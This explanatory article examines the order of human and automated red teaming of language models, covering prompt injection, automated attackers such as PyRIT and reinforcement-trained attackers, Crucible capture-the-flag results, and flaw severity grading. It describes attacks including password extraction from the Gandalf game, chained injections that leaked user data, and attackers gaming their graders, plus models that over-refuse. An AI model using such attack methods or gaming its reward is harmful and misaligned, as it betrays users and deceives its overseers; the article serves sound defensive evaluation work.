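# Human-first or automation-first: the order of effort in red teaming AI systems

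## What the order of testing means and how it could be measured

Red teaming is the practice of testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. The name is military, and according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), the practice began in American Cold War simulations of the 1960s to anticipate Soviet threats. Security specialists still use the term for breaking into networks, but its meaning for AI has narrowed. CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that people at that year's DEF CON hacker conference mostly used it to mean prompting a language model until it misbehaves. The model might explain how to commit a crime, give away personal data or agree with a bigoted statement. Models that read email and edit files for their users can also take harmful actions. In an attack called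 prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a web page or a message to try to make the model follow instructions its developer or user did not authorise.

Developers attack their own systems before release, using people, other AI models or both. A developer that uses both has to decide which goes first. The order could matter a good deal, because whichever goes second can work from what the first has found. It could also matter very little, and it is hard to tell from the usual published numbers.

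### People and automated attackers

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red teaming exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on automation. That ratio reflects published research, and companies may well divide the work differently. The people ranged from crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, to licensed professionals and security practitioners. Some exercises lasted thirty minutes and others two weeks.

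Two papers from 2022 are the usual starting points. The one on human testing, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), described how the AI company Anthropic recruited 324 American crowdworkers, gave them a chat window and a short list of possible topics, and asked them to make an assistant behave badly. The workers produced 38,961 attacks and rated their own success after each conversation. About fifty of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Some reused a template, changing a word or two each time, which made sense because their pay depended on the number of tasks they finished. Even a large crowd can miss a whole area. The researchers saw no attacks on the models' ability to write code, although the models had been trained partly on code.

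Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated red teaming in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One language model wrote questions, the target model answered them, and a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) picked out the offensive answers. The first model generated half a million questions from a one-line instruction, and 3.7% of them (18,444) drew offensive answers. The researchers then trained this model by rewarding it for each offensive answer it drew. One version succeeded on more than 40% of its attempts, but it mostly repeated one successful approach, and 78% of its questions contained the same word.

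Most later automated attackers run a loop. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes its general form, in which an attacking model writes an attack, the target responds, an evaluator judges the exchange, and the attacker uses that judgment to revise its attempt. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker of this general type, trained against a collection of defending models that were learning to resist it at the same time.

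### Human-first, automation-first and the handover

In human-first testing, people search for problems first, and automation then extends or repeats what they found. In automation-first testing, an automated attacker searches first, and people then check its findings and look for what it missed. In interleaved testing, people and automation alternate within one exercise, and each has access to the other's results. All of these depend on a handover, in which people pass a finding to automation, or automation passes one to people, in a form the receiver can use. People usually hand an automated attacker a seed, which is an example, goal or idea that the attacker starts from.

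A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) argued for human-first testing because of the cold start. In a field with no data or templates, automation has nothing to build on, so experts have to supply the first problems and principles. CSET made the related point that software that automates prompting cannot determine what kinds of failure a tester should look for. The weakness of this order is that automation may miss whatever the experts missed. Seeds drawn from Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, would have contained nothing about code.

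The main argument for automation-first testing is that if a machine can find the ordinary flaws cheaply, people need not spend paid hours rediscovering them. But people who start from a machine's list may keep looking in the areas it covers. This is called anchoring, the narrowing of a person's search or judgment by a suggestion seen earlier. They also have to do triage (sorting reported findings into valid and invalid, and ranking the valid ones by severity), and a long list of false alarms could use up the time that automation saved.

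Neither order fully separates human from automated work. Feffer and colleagues point out that a person chooses the instructions even for an automated run. In the experiment by Perez and colleagues, the classifier was trained on conversations in which paid people attacked chatbots, so human work shaped which automated attacks counted as successful. "First" therefore has to mean first to search the target, which an outsider can check, rather than first to contribute an idea.

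### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who argue about the order of testing often cite evidence on two other questions.

One question is whether people or machines find more. OpenAI reports, for instance, that GPT‑Red succeeded in 84% of a set of prompt-injection scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. The two worked independently, so neither could build on the other's findings. The percentages also don't show how many scenarios both broke. GPT‑Red may have broken all of the scenarios that people did, or none of them.

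Another question is whether assistance helps people. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 students test a shopping assistant both with and without AI helpers. The share of each student's attempts that succeeded averaged 4.0% without help and 14.2% with it. About half the students began without the helpers and half began with them, a common way to keep practice and fatigue from favouring one condition. The paper's main results compare assisted with unassisted testing, not one sequence with the other.

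The question about sequencing is whether reversing the order changes the result. A little notation makes the difference plain. Let $H$ be the set of distinct flaws that people find on their own and $A$ the set that automation finds on its own. If neither side sees the other's results, the total is $H \cup A$ whichever goes first, and order makes no difference at all. Now add a handover. Write $A_H$ for what automation finds after receiving the people's findings, and $H_A$ for what people find after receiving the automation's. The effect of order is then

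$$\Delta = |H \cup A_H| - |A \cup H_A|,$$

which is positive when human-first testing finds more. A contest between people and machines gives the sizes of $H$ and $A$. A study of assistance says something about how far people improve with a machine's help, which is closer to $H_A$, though in the classroom the help arrived during the search and not as a finished list. Neither contains $A_H$, so neither gives $\Delta$. It is quite possible for machines to beat people easily, and for people to benefit from machines, while human-first remains the better order.

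### The experiment that would settle it

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares red teaming results with medical trials, and the analogy also suits the order of testing. It would be unfair to compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. A fair test of order would give every team the same target and total budget, assign the order at random, and have judges who do not know which order was used count the distinct severe flaws.

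Each of these conditions takes some work. The target has to stay frozen, since a developer that repairs the first round of flaws before the second round starts has given the second group a harder job. The budget has to cover both human hours and machine attempts, because more attempts find more. If an attack works with probability $p$ on each try, the chance that it works at least once in $K$ tries is

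$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, this is about 0.98. Chouldechova and colleagues took the 392 from a published comparison in which one method had 392 tries at each request and its rival had one. The method with more tries looked far more effective, but much of the difference may have come from the extra tries.

A trial has to randomise whole teams and assign each team only one order, because testers cannot forget the flaws they have already seen in a target. Testers' skill varies so much that a trial with a handful of teams might mostly measure which team had the best tester. The automated attacker should get the same basic instructions in both orders, since Feffer and colleagues found that wording alone changes how often attacks succeed.

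The judges need to be independent of the testers. In the classroom study, the students judged their own results and rated 43% of assisted attempts High or Critical, compared with 14% of unassisted ones. That gap could come from better attacks or from the AI helpers' influence on the ratings. Park and colleagues suggest that in future studies, experts who do not know the condition should judge the conversations. A test of order would also need all the reports in one format before judging, or the writing style would reveal the order to the judges.

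The trial would be more useful with an added group in which people and automation work separately and share nothing. Without it, the trial could show that one order beats the other, but not that either order beats running both separately and pooling the results.

One objection to these measurements, which Chouldechova and colleagues themselves raise, is that much red teaming aims only to show that a failure is possible. A single serious flaw, however it is found, can justify an exercise. The objection is fair, but a developer choosing an order for the next ten exercises is still betting on which order will work better on average.

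### Why success rate is not severity

Attack success rate is the share of attempts or scenarios in which an attack achieves its goal. It is the standard measure in the field. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers and found that 66 used it. Severity is how much harm a flaw could cause if someone exploited it, and it can move in the opposite direction from attack success rate.

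The rate is unreliable even as a measure of frequency. Wan and colleagues ran eight automated evaluators over the same model responses, and the share of attempts judged successful ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the evaluator and the model. Some evaluators count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, while others count only answers that could plausibly do harm. Human reviewers also disagree. When Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers re-rate a thousand of the crowdworkers' conversations on a five-point scale, agreement was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Reducing the scale to yes or no raised it to 0.49.

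The bigger problem is that each attack is recorded only as a success or a failure, regardless of how serious it is. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) gives the example of two hijacked agents. One saves an attacker's note in a file that only the agent can read; the other gives an outsider lasting access to a sensitive document. Both count as one success. In tests on one model, a defence cut the success rate from 48% to 40% of episodes, while the number of episodes in the two worst categories rose from one to three. With fifty episodes each with and without the defence, this is no evidence that the defence makes things worse, but it shows that the success rate can fall while the number of serious failures rises.

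A trial of testing order needs a way to grade each finding. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, describe one used at Scale AI, a company that tests models for other developers. Graders first score what the user asked for, before reading the model's response, because the same request looks innocent next to a harmless response and malicious next to a dangerous one. They then score how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. The two scores together determine whether the finding is rated critical, high or medium. For example, a working security scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target. The testing platform in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) grades findings similarly, by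 combining the type of goal with how fully the model complied.

This suits cases where the user is the attacker. It fits prompt injection less well, because the user's request may be innocent and the harm lies in what the agent does. Owiredu-Ashley's scale seems better for prompt injection because it covers whether the action was reversible, whether it reached anyone else and whether it gave anyone new access.

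### What to count

After findings are graded, someone still has to decide when two of them are the same flaw. Researchers in fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs to make it crash, faced this problem early. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) gives the example of a program that crashes on any input above a certain length, so that countless inputs trigger the same bug. Fuzzing researchers can group crashes partly automatically, by the type of error and the point in the program where it occurred. A language model's harmful answer doesn't come with this information, so judges have to decide what counts as a distinct flaw, preferably before they see any results.

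An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose automation working alone finds 6 flaws in a system.

In the human-first version, people start with no list and find 2 kinds of flaw that automation would have missed. Automation then finds its usual 6 and expands each of the 2 that people found into 5 variants. That makes $6 + 2 \times 5 = 16$ instances, but only $6 + 2 = 8$ distinct flaws.

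In the automation-first version, people receive the 6 known flaws, skip them, and use the time saved to find 3 new kinds. Nobody expands these into more instances, because the automated stage is over. The total is $6 + 3 = 9$ instances, each a distinct flaw.

| Order | Found by automation alone | New kinds found by people | Instances | Distinct flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-first | 6 | 2, each expanded into 5 variants | 16 | 8 |
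| Automation-first | 6 | 3, not expanded | 9 | 9 |

Human-first finds more instances (16 to 9), but automation-first finds more distinct flaws (9 to 8). If each order used 100 attempts and each instance came from a different attempt, the success rates would be 16% and 9%, and human-first would look clearly better in a study that reported only those rates. The extra variants are not extra flaws, but they help a developer check that a repair covers the whole flaw and not just the reported example.

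Accounting for severity can reverse the result again. If both new kinds of flaw in the human-first version are critical, but only one of the three in the automation-first version is, and all other flaws are minor, human-first leads 2 to 1 on distinct critical flaws, the count that matters most for safety.

Part of the gap in instances also comes from whether the human or the automated attacker went last. If the automated attacker then expands the 3 new kinds in the same way, the automation-first version ends with 21 instances and 9 distinct flaws, more of both than the human-first version. However, the extra round makes this interleaved testing, and under a fixed budget it leaves less for the first two rounds.

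The example's result depends mostly on the 3, which assumes that people who see a list of known flaws look elsewhere. If the list anchors them instead and they find only 1 new kind, automation-first finishes with 7 distinct flaws and does worse than human-first on every measure.

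## How developers turn testers' findings into automated tests

In 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each described a broadly human-first approach to red teaming their systems. The Frontier Model Forum (2023), an industry body, had already described this approach as a cycle in which testers' results guide what to measure at scale, and the developer then makes repairs and repeats the measurements to see whether the repairs worked.

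### Why people went first

The best argument for starting with human testers is that a new capability often has no reliable benchmark, and nobody has enough experience with it to know what a good one would measure, as Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues explained in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2024). This cold-start problem recurs with each new kind of model.

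*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that benchmarks measure harms that somebody has already defined. To find out whether a persuasive language model could run a spoken scam from start to finish, the Microsoft team connected the model to speech software and tested it.

Manual testing is slow, though. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Purely manual testing had become impractical, so the team built a toolkit. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes this toolkit, which began as a set of one-off scripts. Microsoft's testers worked by hand first partly because the tools didn't exist yet, so its experience doesn't show whether that order finds more problems.

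Anthropic also wanted a second stage because it believed that expert testing often turns up isolated failures (Lazzaro, 2024, *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized*). These may be serious, but they are hard to fix and don't reveal much about how the model behaves for most users. Automation can help find out whether a failure an expert found is isolated or part of a pattern.

### What testers receive and what they hand back

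OpenAI staff begin a red teaming campaign by deciding which areas matter most, partly from existing evaluation results, and recruit outside testers to suit. Ahmad and colleagues recommend giving each area some starting hypotheses, which they say can usefully "anchor" the findings. The hypotheses could also narrow the search if testers stay close to the company's list, although OpenAI invites them to broaden it.

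Staff then choose which version of the model to share. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but some findings will be obsolete by the time the product is ready. The released product gives the most realistic results, but by then the public has it too. After the handover, a finding from an early version may not reappear simply because the model has changed.

The interface also affects how testers search for problems. Programmatic access lets them run scripts, while the consumer product keeps their testing close to ordinary use. OpenAI has also used special platforms where testers see several responses side by side and answer set questions about them.

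Testers usually report findings in a fixed format, typically with the prompt and response, a category, a risk level, and notes on how the tester chose that level. A program can use the prompt, category and risk level with almost no changes. The notes are harder to convert, but they are probably the most useful part for judging severity.

### One finding, step by step

Testers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can hold a spoken conversation, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered. OpenAI eventually built automated evaluations to detect this. Turning a finding into an automated test takes several steps, and part of the finding can be lost at each one.

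Someone has to notice the problem and think it worth reporting. A tester working through a list of banned topics might have dismissed the voice as a glitch, since the words may have been fine. When OpenAI is looking for new risks, it often gives testers open-ended instructions, which gives them more freedom to make discoveries like this one.

The next step is to reproduce the failure. Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a real failure may not recur on the next attempt. If it occurs in 2% of attempts, ten further tries will all miss it about 82% of the time, and fifty tries about 36% of the time. A developer that discards whatever it cannot reproduce in ten tries would usually discard this failure, even though 2% is a high rate for a product with millions of users. Machines can easily repeat a prompt many times, so automation can help at this stage, well before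 anyone has written a rule. When Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias, for example, it ran each prompt fifty times and had people label the results.

Next, the developer turns the example into a rule. OpenAI asks whether an existing policy covers it and, if none does, whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. For GPT-4o, OpenAI wanted the assistant to keep to its preset voice. This seems a good rule because it covers imitations of anyone, and a program can check it by comparing the output with a known recording. But it doesn't separate the dangerous failures that worried people from minor ones. A copy of a user's voice could help a fraudster, whereas a slight drift in accent is just a defect, and both break the rule. Some findings never become rules, because the company writes the rules and may disagree with outside testers about what is acceptable.

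An automated grader then has to apply the rule. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models do this well for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech or explicit sexual content. The models are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, where the team needed specialists. Automated grading is therefore weakest in fields that produce some of the most dangerous findings.

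A grader can also miss a failure by checking the wrong output. Testers of OpenAI's DALL·E image generators found that "visual synonyms", innocent descriptions of things that look like something forbidden, got past the defences against sexually explicit images. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. Later, for DALL·E 3, it used GPT-4 as a classifier to check that the language model writing the image requests had refused or sufficiently rewritten any prompt that broke the rules. That classifier checks text, and a visual synonym may look harmless as text. A grader has to examine the image to catch it, and OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* mentions evaluations of the final image as well.

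A developer that has a rule and a grader can turn a tester's example into many tests. Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) gives the clearest account of this process. Outside experts began with questions that an ordinary voter might ask and moved on to attempts at misuse. They found that an earlier version of Claude, Anthropic's model, sometimes gave wrong or outdated information about voting. Anthropic then showed a language model a handful of the experts' questions and had it write hundreds more in the same format.

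One resulting set had over 700 questions about running elections in the European Union. Staff checked a random sample of 64 and judged 89% of them to be relevant extensions of the experts' work. At that rate, about 75 questions in the whole set would fail the same check, though with a sample this small the true number could be from about 40 to 150. Anthropic argues that a large set makes up for some noise. This is true if the errors are random, but a larger set doesn't help if the language model never writes a certain kind of question, and sampling the existing questions won't reveal which kinds are missing.

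Visual synonyms show how this could happen. A language model asked to write variants of one reported request will probably produce requests with a similar meaning. But another visual synonym only has to describe something that looks similar, and its meaning may be completely unrelated.

Finally, the questions become a regression test, which the developer reruns after each change to check that old problems have not come back. Anthropic used its set this way. It added Claude's knowledge cutoff date to the system prompt and reported a 47.2% improvement in how well answers mentioned that date. It also trained the model to refer people to authoritative sources and reported a 10.4% improvement, but that figure came from comparing Claude 2 with Claude 3 Opus, which differ in far more than this training.

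A regression test becomes a less reliable measure of the original problem as the model changes, users find new uses for it, and developers train it to pass. After a few releases, a perfect score may only mean that the model handles the questions in the test.

### Software that repeats a person's idea

Software such as PyRIT can carry a human idea through many of these steps. PyRIT has a store of prompts and templates to start from, and "converters" that alter a prompt, for instance by rephrasing it, translating it or turning it into an image. The software sends the result to the target, and a scorer rates the response. An orchestrator controls the sequence, which may run to many turns of conversation. A memory records both the original prompt and the altered one, which helps in a handover because an investigator can trace a successful attack back to the idea behind it.

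Lopez Munoz and colleagues demonstrated PyRIT on Gandalf, a public game in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. A language model running inside PyRIT extracted the passwords for the first four of ten levels. But a person had written the model's objective and had suggested in it a cover story and a way to disguise the answer. In the published example from the first level, the winning message used both of that person's suggestions.

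Some of the most serious attacks were harder to turn into automated tests. In one Microsoft operation, the team combined several techniques against a complete product and extracted private user data. They wrote the prompt injections by hand and had to understand how the parts of the product fitted together. A program that varies one prompt at a time would probably have missed this attack, because each step was useful only in combination with the others.

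People also have to operate the software. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, from the security company Dreadnode, argues that users of PyRIT and similar tools spend more time assembling attacks, converters and scorers than testing. Its lead author, Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, had also worked on both Microsoft papers. Dreadnode's alternative is an agent that takes a goal in ordinary language and chooses from more than 45 attacks and 450 ways of altering a prompt. The company says this cuts weeks of work to hours, though it has an interest in saying so. With such an agent, a tester can hand over a finding as a sentence instead of a program.

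### Training an attacker to pursue many goals

Varying known prompts is a limited form of automation. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to build an attacker that could take many different goals and find several ways to reach each, in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They were addressing a problem from two years earlier, when the attacker trained by Perez and colleagues kept repeating one successful approach.

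The method has two stages. In the first, a language model produces a long list of goals, each with a question for judging success. If the goal is to make a chatbot recommend daily exercise when the user asked about something else, the question is whether the response urges daily exercise. The model can invent these goals from a few examples or extract them from old attacks. For the experiments on unsafe content, Beutel and colleagues extracted them from an Anthropic dataset of attempts by human red teamers, using 5,000 for training and 654 for testing. The old attempts covered a wide range of topics but rarely worked unchanged, and training was supposed to produce attacks that were both varied and effective.

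In the second stage, the attacker learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries things and adjusts to favour whatever earns a reward. It makes several attempts at each goal and can see its earlier ones. The reward is a product of four terms:

$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{diversity}} \times R_{\text{length}}.$$

The success term measures whether the attack worked. In the experiments on unsafe content, half of the score for this term came from the question attached to the goal and half from a general moderation model that detects harmful text. The example term keeps the first attempt close to a sample attack for that goal. The length term discourages padding, which would otherwise be an easy way to make an attack look different.

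The diversity term applies from the second attempt onwards. If $p_T$ is the latest attack and $p_0, \dots, p_{T-1}$ are the earlier ones, it is

$$R_{\text{diversity}} = 1 - \max_{t<T}\ \text{sim}(p_t, p_T),$$

so the attacker earns little if its new attack closely resembles any previous one. In the full version, the similarity measure ignores the part of the text that reflects the goal. Otherwise the attacker could use the same trick on two topics and get credit for variety.

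Multiplying the terms stops the attacker from neglecting one of them. If one attack scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for diversity, and another scores 0.45 for both, multiplying favours the balanced attack, 0.20 to 0.09, whereas adding would favour the lopsided one, 1.0 to 0.9.

The target was GPT-4 Turbo, a strong model at the time but now long out of date. The table gives the results for unsafe content, averaged over ten attempts per goal. Higher diversity scores mean more varied attacks.

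| What the attacker's training rewarded | Attempts that drew unsafe content | Attempts that met the specific goal | Overall diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack training, one example in the prompt | 1% | no figure | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Unsafe content only | 96% | 0% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Unsafe content and novelty (an earlier method) | 69% | 1% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Specific goals, one attempt at a time | 89% | 15% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
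| Specific goals and difference from earlier attempts | 86% | 3% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, with difference measured by style | 79% | 3% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The method worked on the usual measures. The full version succeeded somewhat less often than an attacker trained only to elicit unsafe content, but its attacks were far more varied. Results differed considerably between training runs, and Beutel and colleagues note that diversity scores can mislead. Attacks from the earlier novelty method scored higher on diversity than those from the simplest trained attacker but looked much alike to a human reader.

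The column on specific goals matters most for a handover. The two multi-attempt versions drew unsafe content in around four-fifths of attempts but produced the specific content they were after in only 3%. Beutel and colleagues explain that the attacker often concentrated on triggering the moderation model and largely ignored the individual goal. An expert who handed over 100 specific worries could therefore get back many successful attacks and an excellent attack success rate, even though almost none of the attacks addressed those worries.

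The problem did not arise in a separate experiment on prompt injection, where the question attached to each goal was the only test of success. Trained attackers succeeded in 32% to 42% of attempts there, compared with 2% for the untrained one. So an automated attacker can pursue the goals people give it, provided that it has no easier way to earn the reward. It could still learn to fool the grader instead of the target, which Beutel and colleagues call an open problem.

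### Passing findings back to people

Ahmad and colleagues wrote that manual, automated and mixed testing had all informed one another at OpenAI. They also hoped that better automation would let people concentrate on the most valuable areas and spend less time reading harmful material. This is close to the argument for automation-first testing. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), published to introduce both papers, added that more capable models could help to brainstorm goals and judge success, jobs that people normally do in human-first testing.

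Nearly all the detailed examples are of findings that people passed to machines. Anthropic did send generated election questions back to its experts, but it wanted them to check the questions, not look for new problems. A better example of a discovery tool is ARES, which the AI company Faculty describes in *Beyond manual red teaming*. ARES generates conversations with a target model, and an expert who sees something promising can take over at any point and continue by hand. The expert gets the whole exchange and not just a verdict, so less information is lost in the handoff.

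By 2026, some of the seeds came from sources other than testers. Anthropic reported that year that its latest election tests used 600 prompts, half harmful and half legitimate, based on how people talk to Claude about elections. The legitimate prompts guard against a model that refuses too much. Turning testers' attacks into automated tests can create this problem, since a model that refused every question about elections would do very well on a test made only of attacks. Other automation, such as OpenAI's GPT‑Red, had moved further from human examples.

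### Whether anyone compared the orders

None of these documents compares human-first with automation-first testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that PyRIT helped them find important flaws faster and test more broadly, which is plausible, but they don't report how many flaws they found with and without it. Anthropic compared models before and after repairs, and Beutel and colleagues compared automated attackers with each other. Faculty ran a controlled experiment in which seven biology experts tested two models with and without ARES, but it tested whether the tool helped the experts, and the company warns that the sample was small.

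Over several releases, it also becomes harder to tell whether human or automated testing came first. OpenAI's staff consult existing evaluation results before they choose areas for outside testers, and some of those evaluations came from earlier testers' findings. OpenAI may therefore have run automated tests on a given model before outside testers examined it, even though it describes its method as starting with people.

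A developer could answer part of the question with little extra work by using the reports it already has. It would keep a copy of the model that the experts tested and run an automated attacker on it twice with the same budget, once without the experts' findings and once with them as seeds. In the earlier notation, these runs give $A$ and $A_H$, and the difference between them shows how much the experts' findings helped the automated attacker. Measuring $H_A$, what people find after seeing the automated attacker's results, would take more work because it needs a second group of experts who have not seen the model before.

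## Manual, automated and mixed attacks on the Crucible platform

Developers have not compared the two orders, but the security company Dreadnode has records of many people attacking the same targets using any method they liked. Its free platform, Crucible, hosts capture-the-flag challenges, where players try to extract a hidden string of text (the flag) from a protected system. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Pearce and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges involving language models. The attempts ran over 400 days, from February 2024 to March 2025.

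In some challenges the model had instructions to keep the flag secret. In others it controlled a database or could run commands, and the player had to get information through the model. The median user made 18 attempts, while the busiest made 37,698, about 18% of the total. One hard challenge, brig1, drew about a quarter of all attempts.

Only 2% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried. The study's main results define attack success rate the second way, as the share of user-challenge pairs that ended in a solution. Each pair covers everything one user did on one challenge.

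### Telling scripts from people

Users could type into a chat window or send messages from a program, and Dreadnode supplied sample code. The choice of interface doesn't show whether an attack was manual, automated or mixed, because people can also use the code to send one handwritten message at a time. Dreadnode's *Challenges with Chat Interfaces* recommends that experienced users route their chat through other software. Mulla and colleagues therefore had to infer the method from users' behaviour.

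The researchers first grouped attempts into sessions, starting a new one whenever a user paused for more than five minutes. They used simple rules for the clearest cases, classifying a session as automated if it had over 1,000 requests, or more than 40 in any minute, and as manual if it had ten or fewer requests. They also labelled 159 sessions by hand, then trained a classifier on features such as the number of requests, the regularity of their timing and the variety of internet addresses they came from.

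Sessions that this classifier marked as automated went to two language models, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, which also read the messages. Claude flagged 580 sessions and GPT-4o flagged 881. A session counted as automated if either model flagged it. Mulla and colleagues call this a majority rule, although a majority of two judges would need both. They chose it to miss as little automation as possible and acknowledge that it probably mislabels some manual sessions. The final count was 868 automated sessions out of 19,823, but this rule should give at least 881.

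A bigger problem is that the classifier relied most on the number of requests, so "automated" partly means "made many attempts". Someone who tried five times and left was classified as manual and probably failed. About 41% of users never solved anything, and brief visits like this could account for many of the manual failures.

It is hard to say how many more attempts automated sessions made than manual ones. The paper reports averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session, but 868 automated sessions at 472.5 attempts each would total about 410,000, nearly twice the whole dataset. If the manual average is right, the automated one must be about 72.

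Even that difference could produce a large gap through persistence alone. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 15% in 8 attempts and about 76% in 72. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and many users came back for further sessions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) adds that open contests mix experts with beginners, which makes the average human attacker look weak.

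### Manual, automated and mixed results

| How the user attacked the challenge | User-challenge pairs | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Manual sessions only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |
| Any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
| Automated sessions only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Both manual and automated sessions | 187 | 63.1% |

The 69.5% in the second row is the weighted average of the two rows below it:

$$\frac{160 \times 76.9\% + 187 \times 63.1\%}{347} \approx 69.5\%.$$

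The 347 pairs are 5.2% of all pairs, but the paper's abstract gives 5.2% as the share of *users* who automated.

Mulla and colleagues recommend a human-first order, in which people use their creativity to find a promising approach and a program then explores variations on it. Yet users who mixed manual and automated attacks did about 14 percentage points worse than those who only automated.

That result doesn't refute the recommendation, because the mixed group doesn't test it. The group includes people who began by hand and then wrote a script, people who gave up on a script and switched to working by hand, and people whose manual and automated efforts were unrelated. If any of them captured the flag by hand, the study still counted it as a success for automation.

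The mixed group probably also had the harder cases. A user who succeeds with one method has little reason to try the other, so many who tried both must have failed at first. Similarly, patients who need a second drug tend to be sicker than those who recover on the first, but this doesn't mean the second drug does harm.

The five-minute rule also makes the groups less distinct. If a user explores by hand, quickly adapts the sample code and captures the flag in one sitting, the whole session could count as automated, and the user as purely automated. Another user who does the same but takes ten minutes to write the script would have two sessions and count as mixed. Some of the best examples of human-first testing may therefore be in the purely automated group.

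### Who automated, and when

Users also chose whether to automate, which makes the main comparison hard to interpret. Mulla and colleagues point out that someone who can solve a challenge by hand in a few minutes won't bother to write a script, while someone who is stuck might. They suggest this could exaggerate automation's advantage on the hardest challenges. It seems at least as likely to hide some of that advantage, since people solve the easy cases by hand and use automation on the ones where manual attempts have already failed. But people who write scripts are probably more skilled and committed than the average user, which would make automation look better than it is.

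The choice of challenge doesn't explain the gap. The paper's results for each challenge imply that manual users would have solved about 48% if they had attempted the challenges in the same proportions as automated users, which is almost exactly what they did solve. Excluding the two challenges that no manual user solved, the success rates are roughly 54% for manual users and 71% for automated ones. Automated users had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, though often there were only a handful of them.

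Users who automated their attacks did better on the same puzzles, but the data can't separate the effect of their scripts from the effect of their skill and patience.

Some handovers from manual to automated work may also be missing from the records. The platform hosted a contest in October 2024 for GovTech, a Singapore government agency, and 598 of the study's users connected from Singapore. GovTech's *Singapore AI CTF (26 Oct 2024)* (2024) describes teams of up to four people. One teammate could have found an opening by hand and told another what to script. If they had separate accounts, they would appear in the records as one purely manual user and one purely automated user. If they shared an account from several internet addresses, the classifier might have labelled their teamwork as automation.

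### Inconsistent solving times

Mulla and colleagues report that successful manual attacks were faster than successful automated ones, with median times of 1.5 and 11.6 minutes. The paper describes this as a 5.2-fold difference, but 11.6 divided by 1.5 is about 7.7. It also gives a median of 22 minutes for all successful users. The three medians cannot all describe the same set of solutions, because the median of a combined group has to lie between the medians of its parts.

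The popcorn challenge, which involves a chatbot with access to a database, has a similar problem. The results table shows no manual solutions, and so no manual solving time, but the text gives times of 167 minutes for manual solutions and 82 minutes for automated ones.

Averages are even less useful than medians here because solve times include any days or weeks a user spent away between the first attempt and the successful one. On one challenge, whatistheflag4, the median manual solution took 3.9 minutes and the median automated one took 25.8 minutes, but the averages were 321 hours for manual solutions and 0.6 hours for automated ones. A few users who came back much later could have caused that reversal.

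Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) used these times again in *AIRTBench*, a follow-up in which they gave AI agents 70 Crucible challenges. The best agent solved 43. They report that agents were over 5,000 times more efficient than people on hard challenges, but the human average on one of these was 1,296 hours, or 54 days, which must include a lot of time spent doing something else. Their human baseline also includes ten solutions to popcorn, although the first study attributed every solution of that challenge to users who automated, so some of the "human" results that the agents beat may have come from people running scripts.

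The success rates are more reliable than the times. The overall rate of 49% matches the total of the solutions listed for each challenge and is consistent with the rates for the separate groups.

### The unused timestamps

Crucible recorded the time, text and outcome of every attempt, so one can tell from the records whether the user in each of the 187 mixed pairs began with a manual or an automated session. Mulla and colleagues did not publish a comparison of pairs that began manually with pairs that began with automation. Their appendices cover the challenges, the models and the users' countries, but not which method came first.

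Someone with the data could do this fairly easily. They would exclude the pairs in which the user's first method succeeded, since a later switch couldn't have contributed to the solution. Among the rest, they would compare how often switching from manual to automated attacks led to a solution with how often the opposite switch did, adjusting for each challenge's difficulty.

The text of the attempts could also show whether a user carried an idea from manual work into a script. The user probably did if the script's first messages reused the wording of the last manual ones. If the messages had nothing in common, the user may have just changed tools.

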